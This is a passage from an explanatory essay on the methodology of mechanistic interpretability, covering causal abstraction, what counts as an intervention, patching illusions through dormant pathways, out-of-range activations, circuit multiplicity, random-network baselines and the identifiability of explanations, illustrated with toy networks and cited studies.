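Causal abstraction seems to offer another answer, because it maps interventions on a detailed, low-level model to interventions on a simpler, high-level one. In an appendix, Jørgensen and colleagues object that this answer leads to an infinite regress. To know whether an action counts as a low-level intervention, we need an interpretation of the low-level model, which would presumably require a still more detailed model, and so on.

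They allow an exception for neural networks. A network literally is a causal model, since its designers built it to compute the model's functions in the order the model specifies. Setting a neuron to 0 has an unambiguous meaning, so the regress stops there. Even the circular interpretation is harmless here, because we have independent reasons to think that one particular causal model is correct. The same reasoning applies to weights.

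It does not extend automatically to "the plural detector" or "the subtotal". In another of their examples, a variable takes the values 1 to 4 equally often, and a high-level model that describes it with two independent binary digits passes a standard test for abstraction. But setting the variable to 1 sets both digits to 0. Under the single-variable rule, this counts as setting the second digit to 0, so the model wrongly predicts that the first will still vary. A hidden unit that stores two features would raise the same difficulty.

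Suppose the researcher sets d to 0, sees the pronoun change along with the verb, and discards the result because the ablation "also disturbed something else". If the changed pronoun is her only evidence of a disturbance, she is reasoning like Sofia. Her objection would be legitimate if she found in the log that her code had overwritten a second unit, because she could discover this without assuming that the plural detector affects only verbs.

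Alignment maps can hide the same circularity. If a researcher fixes the map in advance, "set the subtotal to 9" specifies definite changes to the network, and a wrong output is evidence against the algorithm. But distributed alignment search trains the map to give the predicted outputs, so it selects those changes by their results, much as Sofia did. The predictions can still fail when the researcher tests the finished map on new inputs.

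### Woodward's conditions

James Woodward's definition of an intervention puts conditions on how the change comes about instead of on its results. For I to be an intervention on X with respect to Y:

- I causes X.
- When I takes certain values, X no longer depends on its other causes.
- Any effect of I on Y goes through X.
- I is independent of anything else that causes Y by a route that avoids X.

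A researcher who sets the outgoing weight W of the three-path network to 0 meets all four conditions. The command determines W, affects the output only through W, and is unrelated to the choice of input. No way of raising total cholesterol meets all four, because each works by changing LDL or HDL, which affect the disease by routes that do not go through the total.

These conditions may also seem circular, because they require causal knowledge. Woodward answers that we need to know how I is related to X and to the other causes of Y, but not whether X causes Y. Omar could investigate whether his procedure acts directly on A without already knowing whether B does. Critics such as Baumgartner and Drouet, whom Jørgensen and colleagues cite, reply that interventionism alone can never justify the claim that something is an intervention. With a network, we are in a much better position than Omar,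 because we can read the routes from the code. We can also see from the code which numbers we changed, but not whether the network is still working in its usual way.

### Patches that activate dormant pathways

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe an intervention that changes the output in the expected way but may do so by an unexpected route. It patches activations along a single direction v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. The trouble arises when v mixes two other directions:

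v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

The activation along the disconnected direction differs between the two inputs but has no effect on the output. The activation along the dormant direction could affect the output but is the same on both inputs. Patching along v turns part of the difference along the disconnected direction into a change along the dormant one.

In the three-path network, for example, raising h2 and h3 by the same amount doesn't change the output, because their outgoing weights are 3 and −3. The direction (1, 1)/√2 is therefore disconnected for these two units. The direction (1, −1)/√2 is dormant, because h2 and h3 are equal on every input. The formula then gives v = (1, 0), which is h2 alone. The table shows the output at x = −1, normally 0, after patching in values from x = 1.

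| Units patched | z |
|---|---|
| h2 and h3 | 0 |
| h2 | 3 |
| h3 | −3 |
| h1, h2 and h3 | 2 |

Patching h2 alone has a larger effect than patching everything.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in the task about Mary and John. A direction in one MLP layer seemed to encode the positions of the names, although the layer contributes very little to the task. Patching along that direction scored 46.7% on their measure of output change, while patching the whole layer scored −8%, a small change the wrong way. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model that did seem to carry this information and confirmed its role with further experiments.

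Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. The three-path network supports their objection to the definition. Unit h2 fits the formula exactly, but it is hardly an artefact of the patch, because it has its own weights and passes its own signal to the output.

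Makelov and colleagues accept that a layer could contain two parts that carry the same information and cancel. But they expect the directions at issue to exist in every MLP layer between two components that communicate, and they consider it implausible that all of these layers contain parts that cancel. Both sides can agree that patching h2 raises z by 3. It would be a mistake to infer from this that the network relies on h2 to tell positive inputs from negative ones, as patching h2 and h3 together shows.

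Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison into a general check. They prove that if one splits a set of activations into perpendicular parts and patches each part separately, the separate effects sum to the effect of patching everything at once, as long as the changes are small enough for a linear approximation. One part's effect can therefore exceed the total effect only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction, as h3 does above.

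Training often selects such parts. On CausalGym, a benchmark for these methods, distributed alignment search scored a median of two to three times as high as patching the whole state. In one small model, a learned direction moved the preference between "terrible" and "great" three times as far as switching the input to the other movie review did. The usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of switching the input, most of the excess disappeared. So a larger effect is not by itself better evidence that a direction carries a concept.

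### Activations outside the normal range

A more general worry is that interventions create activations the network never produces on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* for three common methods, including distributed alignment search and adding the average difference between two classes. With each method, the altered activations differed from normal ones more than normal ones differ from each other.

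They give a small example of how this can mislead. Four activations a1 to a4 feed three hidden units:

u1 = ReLU(0.75a1 + 0.25a2 + 0.5a4 − 0.5)
u2 = ReLU(a2 − 0.5)
u3 = ReLU(a1 + a2 − a3 − a4)

The network computes three units, u1, u2 and u3, from four activations and answers "A" if u1 + u2 + u3 is above 0. Inputs of class A produce the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). In all four cases, u3 is 0. The class A average minus the class B average is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the answer changes to "A" as intended. But u1 and u2 are both 0, and the answer changes only because u3, a unit that normal class A inputs never use, is now 0.5.

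Such a change can also have delayed effects. Grant and colleagues add a signal from the surrounding context that can switch the answer to a third class, C. On normal inputs, the signal must exceed 1.25 to do this, but with u3 at 0.5, any signal above 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested only signals of 0.75 or less would think the patch had worked perfectly.

As a safeguard, they suggest moving the altered activations to the nearest mixture of normal class A activations. In the example, this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), u3 returns to 0, and the answer is no longer "A". But the correction also cancels the patch on the other class B case, where the answer had changed through u1, a unit that class A inputs do use. So if an effect disappears after the correction, that doesn't prove a normally silent unit caused it.

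Grant and colleagues also trained alignment maps to keep altered activations close to normal ones. In a language model with seven billion parameters, this reduced the divergence between the two without lowering interchange accuracy, as long as the extra training term had a small weight. In a small artificial task, maps trained this way worked better on new classes. They caution that a smaller divergence makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out.

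Unlike Sofia's objection, the objection that activations left their normal range need not be circular, because a researcher can record that range on ordinary inputs and check the altered values against it without knowing which hypothesis is being tested. But rejecting every unusual state would be too strict. For example, we could never separate the paths of the three-path network, because changing one hidden unit alone creates an unusual state. Whether an unusual state matters depends on the claim. If the next layer's weights completely cancel a change, it doesn't undermine a claim about that layer's output, but it may mislead someone studying one of those weights.

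### Whether changing weights avoids the problem

Deleting a weight leaves the activations that enter its layer at their normal values, which is an advantage over patching them. The layer's output can still leave its normal range, and the next layer then receives it. To see this, extend the three-path network with a later unit k and a final output y:

k = ReLU(z − 4)
y = z − 6k

For inputs up to 2, z is at most 4, so k is 0 and y equals z. The table shows what happens at x = 1 when we weaken or delete the outgoing weight of h3.

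| Outgoing weight of h3 | z | k | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (trained value) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 5 | 1 | −1 |

Path 3 normally lowers the output y by 3. Deleting its weight should raise y to 5, but the deletion activates k, and y instead falls by 3 to −1. A researcher who concluded from this that path 3 normally raises the output would have the sign wrong. Weakening the weight slightly gives the right sign, and recording k shows where the usual computation breaks down.

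Weight edits can also work through dormant pathways. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one weight edit, the kind that ROME makes. Such an edit can insert a new fact through a pathway that the model did not use for the old one. They propose that this explains why Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed at layers where tracing does not detect the fact.

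## Whether the evidence singles out one explanation

Even when researchers agree on exactly what an intervention changed, its result may fit more than one explanation of the network. Statisticians face the same problem when their data fit several hypotheses equally well. Joshi and colleagues borrow three of their terms for interpretability:

- An estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question being asked.
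- An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart.
- An estimand is identifiable if it has the same value under every hypothesis that still fits the evidence and assumptions.

An estimand can therefore be identifiable even when the evidence leaves many hypotheses standing, as long as they all agree about that quantity.

### One claim about a component

The outgoing weights of the three-path network, (2, 3, −3), can be split into an active component, which produces the output, and an idle one, which contributes nothing. Whether path 1 belongs to the active component depends on the split. As shown earlier, (2, 0, 0) + (0, 3, −3) and (0, 5, −3) + (2, −2, 0) are both valid, as is any other split in which the active component's entries add up to 2.

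Suppose the evidence consists of the outputs on ordinary inputs when any fraction of the idle component is deleted. All these splits fit this evidence, so they form an equivalence class. The table compares three estimands under two of the splits.

| Estimand | Active component (2, 0, 0) | Active component (0, 5, −3) | Identifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the active component alone at x = 1 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
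| Change in z at x = 1 when we set the outgoing weight of h1 to 0 | −2 | −2 | Yes |
| Weight of path 1 within the active component | 2 | 0 | No |

The claim about path 1 depends on the last row, so this evidence cannot settle it.

Another intervention can shrink the class. Setting h1 to 0 at x = 1 makes the network output 0. Deleting (0, 3, −3) as well leaves the output at 0, but deleting (2, −2, 0) instead raises it to 2. If we require an idle component to stay idle when h1 is off, its entry for path 1 must be 0, so the active component's entry must be 2. The estimand is now identifiable, but the active component as a whole is not, because (2, 1, −1) is also allowed.

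This answer depends on which interventions we assume an idle component must stay idle under. If it also had to stay idle when only h2 is off, (0, 3, −3) would fail, and (0, 0, 0) would be the only idle component.

### Exhaustive searches of small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues searched for every valid explanation of small networks trained on Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), Méloux's team tried two strategies. The first finds a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that reproduces the behaviour, and then interprets it. The second proposes an algorithm and then looks for it in the network.

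Both strategies produced more than one explanation. The search found several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network under interventions. The number of valid explanations increased greatly with the size of the network. Finding several matching algorithms is expected, given the proof that a flexible enough alignment map can match a network to any algorithm for its function, but the different error-free circuits do not depend on such maps.

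### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but researchers can repeat a search for one and compare the results. Makou and colleagues did this with a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C, and has to continue with D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a mixed control condition. They tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and ran the search three times for each model and condition, using fresh words each time. This produced 75 circuits.

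The search method ACDC tests the connections between attention heads and MLP layers one at a time. It replaces the signal on a connection with the signal from a corrupted prompt, and removes the connection if the output barely changes.

Circuits from different frequency bands differed, but in the largest model, repeating the search within a band changed the circuit almost as much as changing the band did. Two circuits from the same band shared on average 38.5% of the connections that appeared in either, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. A researcher with only one circuit per band would miss this and might conclude that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

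To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the connections found in all five conditions, then added those found in only one. The added connections' average gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of their gain on the condition they came from, depending on the model. Specialised connections would have helped mainly with words from their own band. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy.

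But deleting any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to less than 0.5%. Someone who found only one circuit could have shown that it was necessary for the task and that it reproduced most of the model's accuracy, without learning that a quite different set of connections would pass the same tests.

The researchers also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that six of these networks used different components for each rule. The tests detected both the structural and the functional difference.

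The case for a single copying mechanism is therefore fairly strong, but the circuits are not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, while circuits found with more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the circuits for rare words. They did not test for differences inside a component, so the results do not show which weights within an attention head do the copying.

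### Separate groups of neurons with the same effect

In one group intervention, Goodfire, an interpretability company, removed 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B. This changed the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 with these neurons removed, compared with 0.91 when 18 random neurons were removed instead.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asks how much of such a group is needed and whether other neurons could do the same. He studied three smaller models with questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. A group of 12 has only 4,096 subsets, so he could test them all.

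Replacing all 12 activations made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing random groups never had this effect. The smallest subset that produced the effect contained one to eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each produced it.

These separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the intermediate one. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of 13 with a larger margin. He chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation.

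Suppose each of the 12 neurons in the group lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 2.5, any three neurons change the answer, and the group contains four separate sets of three. If the margin is 6.5, it takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must share at least two. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases. Yavuz found that the neurons' effects were roughly additive, so this arithmetic probably explains part of his result. If we measured the change in the margin instead of whether the answer changes, many of the alternative subsets would no longer count as equivalent.

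His study is a pilot with at most 11 questions per model, and it covers only subsets of the 12 neurons he selected. It shows that alternatives exist within these groups, but not how many exist in the whole model.

### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Another approach is to ask whether two networks use the same algorithm without first identifying that algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) starts from the principle that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

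Their test makes variants of each network by changing components that seem irrelevant to the task. It then checks whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variant more closely than those of the other network, allowing for linear transformations. If the two networks use the same algorithm, the network's own variant should be the closer match about half the time.

Each round includes one such comparison for each of the two networks, so the average number of yes answers per round, m, lies between 0 and 2. The score is 1 − |m − 1|. If each comparison gives a yes half the time, m is 1 and the score is 1. If both comparisons always give a yes, m is 2 and the score is 0.

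Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four were based on sorting and two on counting. They made 100 networks for each algorithm, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

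They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task about Mary and John. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies that found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia.

The agreement is not fully independent, because Sun and Toneva used those circuits to decide which components they could change. If a circuit is one of several, changing components outside it might also alter the algorithm. The test with the six known algorithms is better evidence, though hand-written networks may be tidier than trained ones.

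### Whether the multiplicity is real

These studies differ on how much it matters that several explanations fit. Makou and colleagues regard the band-specific connections as by-products of the search and warn against inferring different mechanisms from different circuits. The exhaustive search supports a more troubling conclusion because it found different algorithms that matched the same network. Makou and colleagues present their results as evidence that the problem extends to larger models. Their experiment shows this for circuits, but it found only one way of copying.

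Whether researchers notice differences between circuits also depends on how finely they compare them. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of a component if the search selected any of them. Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, since much of that accuracy came from the extra connections. At that level, the differences between circuits are easy to miss. Sun and Toneva's comparison is coarser still because it ignores individual connections, yet it could distinguish sorting from counting.

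Whether the multiplicity is an artefact therefore depends on the claim. The 75 circuits give little reason to doubt that the model copies a word by finding its earlier context, but they often differ on whether a particular connection belongs to the mechanism. In the largest model, only 15.4% of the connections found appeared in all five conditions. A claim about a particular weight is at least as fine-grained as a claim about a connection, so anyone making one cannot simply dismiss such differences as noise.

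### Plausible explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it what the people were feeling. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals seemed to track the photographs. The analysis had tested very many places without correcting for the number of tests. At a 5% error rate, 1,000 tests of pure noise give about 50 false positives.

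*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. The researchers gave BERT random weights and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several directions in its activations correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier could predict whether it was positive from the activations better than chance. The paper also cites studies in which sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction gave plausible explanations of random networks.

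The comparison with the salmon is not exact, because a random network does receive the sentences and gives different words different activations. Some information about "terrible" and "wonderful" is therefore bound to survive, and the classifier's success can be real, but it would be a mistake to attribute that success to something the network learned.

One remedy is to apply the method to both the trained network and randomised copies of it, and to count only results that clearly exceed those from the copies. Méloux and colleagues report that this removes some false discoveries about trained networks and substantially reduces the apparent size of other effects. But they call this test a very low bar, because a trained network can differ from a random one in many ways even if the explanation is wrong.

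Random neurons are an equally limited control, because a larger effect from the chosen neurons doesn't show what information they hold. In another experiment, Yavuz chose 12 neurons in a small model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But the margin barely changed when he replaced the chosen neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and he found no evidence that this signal carried information about Paris or any other city.

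### Explanations as statistical estimates

Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as an estimate that can be wrong and has a margin of error. On this view, an interpretability task has three parts: a distribution μ over causal questions about the network, a set E of allowed explanations, and a measure D of how far an answer is from the truth. The error of an explanation e is its average over the questions:

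L(e) = E_q[ D(q(C), S_e(q)) ]

Here E_q is the average over questions q drawn from μ, q(C) is the network's true answer to q, and S_e(q) is the explanation's answer. The task is identifiable if only one explanation in the set has the lowest error, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore.

For example, suppose the allowed explanations of the three-path network are z = 2h1 and z = h1 + h2, and the error is the squared difference.

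| Question at x = 1 | Network | z = 2h1 | z = h1 + h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the output? | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| What is it if we set h1 to 0? | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| What is it if we set h2 to 0? | −1 | 2 | 1 |

If we ask only the first question, both explanations have zero error, so the task is not identifiable. If we ask the first two equally often, only z = 2h1 has zero error. If we ask all three equally often, z = 2h1 has an average error of 9/3 = 3 and z = h1 + h2 has an average error of 5/3, so the second explanation is the unique best one, although it is still a poor account of the network. Identifiability guarantees a single best explanation among those allowed, which can still be wrong.

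The proposal clarifies which claims more data can help with. Méloux and colleagues point out that the average effect of changing one component is identifiable, because the network and the intervention are fully specified. Measuring it on more prompts makes the estimate more precise. But the claim that the mechanism is located in that component is not identifiable if another pathway could do the same job, and repeating the measurement would not resolve the ambiguity. In that case, reporting a range of explanations that fit would be more honest than reporting one.

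They call the framework tentative, and someone still has to choose which questions to ask and how often. As the table shows, that choice can determine which explanation wins. But researchers already make that choice implicitly when they select prompts and interventions, and stating it would at least let others object.

### What interpretability papers state

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the estimand, the kinds of intervention it covers, and the equivalence class of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. They do not always require a unique explanation. A classifier can work with any invertible linear remixing of a model's features, but editing a single fact may require separating the individual features.

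They distinguish two ways a claim can go beyond its evidence. It may be on a higher rung of the causal ladder than the evidence, or it may be on the right rung but assume that no other explanation fits. Their pilot study of 186 claims measured only the first, and 53.5% of the claims they could score might be read as too strong. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain it.

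The exact figure is uncertain. A language model made the initial classifications, and seven models, including the same one, later repeated them with only moderate agreement. People checked 43 of the claims against the papers and found no errors in 84% of them. Hedged claims such as "may encode" counted the same as unhedged ones. Excluding phrases like "the circuit", which may be just a name, lowered the figure to 47%.

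Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined whether ten papers from four areas of interpretability stated the assumptions behind their causal claims. An experiment that patches a set of components, for example, may assume that the set includes every relevant pathway and that patching does not activate a dormant one. None of the papers had a section devoted to such assumptions. Six discussed some of them, and four did not state any. Five treated a good score on a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim, without saying what else would have to be true.

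Lin and Liu selected these papers deliberately instead of at random, and one person coded them. They then had two people code 30 papers and again reported no dedicated sections. This adds little, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and an abstract does not show whether the paper has such a section. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions. Their agreement on this item was 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

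The two audits are therefore weak evidence about how common these problems are, but better evidence that they occur in well-known papers. Lin and Liu's main argument doesn't depend on the counts, since an experiment can measure an effect perfectly without showing which mechanism produced it. Lin and Liu recommend that authors number their assumptions and say what result would count against each one, though they acknowledge that this could become a formality.

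### Counterfactuals that one can compute

Joshi and colleagues also say that counterfactual claims remain "largely unverifiable" without controlled supervision. This is a serious problem in fields where researchers cannot rerun a case with one thing changed.

Pearl's procedure for answering counterfactual questions has three steps: inferring the unobserved facts of the case from what happened, making the hypothetical change, and working out what would have followed with those facts unchanged. Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching carries out only the second step, because the others require a structural causal model.

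But the code of a deterministic network already provides such a model when the input is recorded. Suppose the three-path network received x = 1 and output 2, and we ask what it would have output had the outgoing weight of h1 been 1. There are no unobserved facts to infer, so we change the weight, run the network on x = 1 again, and get 1. Yavuz did something similar thousands of times, rerunning the same prompt with different subsets of neurons altered.

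The difficulty returns when records are missing. Suppose we know only that the output was 0, and we ask what it would have been if h1's bias had been 1. The answer is 0 if x was −1, but 1 if x was −0.5, because h1 would then have been 0.5.

Random choices cause the same problem. Suppose a program writes "cold" whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below the probability of "cold", and changing one weight lowers this probability from 0.8 to 0.5. With the changed weight, the program would still have written "cold" if the recorded number was 0.3, but not if it was 0.6. If we know only that the program wrote "cold", the number could have been anything below 0.8, so the chance that it would still have written "cold" is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%.

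Exact reruns also have practical limits. Large models often use low-precision arithmetic, where grouping the computations differently can change the result. When Yavuz repeated some of his measurements with a different grouping, the values differed from the originals by up to half a logit. This difference is too small to matter for most of his results, but it could reverse a close one.

Joshi and colleagues' argument is stronger when the counterfactual concerns a concept. Suppose we ask whether a model would have written "they" if it had not recognised a plural subject. In the earlier example with the plural unit d, setting d to 0 makes the model write "it", while deleting the weight from d to the verb score leaves "they". We can compute both results exactly, but the question does not determine which one answers it.

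The same applies to one of their own examples, the question of whether the output would have differed if the parameters "had encoded different knowledge". Many settings of the weights might fit that description, and they could give different outputs.

Sometimes we cannot even tell from the data which concept a direction in the activations represents. If every positive review in a dataset is about films and every negative one is about food, a direction that separates them could represent sentiment, topic or both. Changing the activation along this direction has a definite effect, but we could not tell whether that effect shows what the model would have done if the review had been negative. To find out, we would need reviews in which topic and sentiment vary separately.

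### Whether usefulness is enough

A pragmatist might reply that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it is useful. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues took this position in 2025. They proposed judging methods by their results on proxy tasks, chosen so that success would show progress towards an ultimate goal. This avoids relying on measures such as the sparsity of a set of features, which may reveal little about what a model has learned.

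Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a proxy task matters only if it carries over to the goal. Several explanations may lead to success on the proxy, and some of them may fail elsewhere. For example, classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features can stop working when the type of text changes. Anyone who expects the success to carry over is making a claim about identifiability, even if they don't say so, because they must think the proxy has ruled out the explanations that would fail.

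The pragmatist can respond by testing on more tasks, including ones that differ greatly from the proxy. Joshi and colleagues accept that extensive testing partly solves the problem. They think a theory of identifiability could also predict which changes will cause failures, but they have not yet shown this in practice. The theory's guarantees also depend on assumptions that would themselves need testing.

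The two positions are also more compatible than this exchange suggests. Méloux and colleagues call themselves pragmatists and deny that a network has a single correct explanation, since different purposes require different ones. But they still want the evidence to determine the best explanation for a given purpose.

How much identifiability we need depends on our goal. Three edits made the three-path network output 5 at x = 1, and testing them at x = 2 rules out only the added bias. The other two, raising the outgoing weight of h1 and deleting path 3, give the same outputs on every input, so a pragmatist has no reason to prefer one until someone wants to change the network again. But because their outputs are identical, we can't use a proxy task based only on the edited networks' outputs to determine whether path 1 or path 3 was responsible for the original answer.
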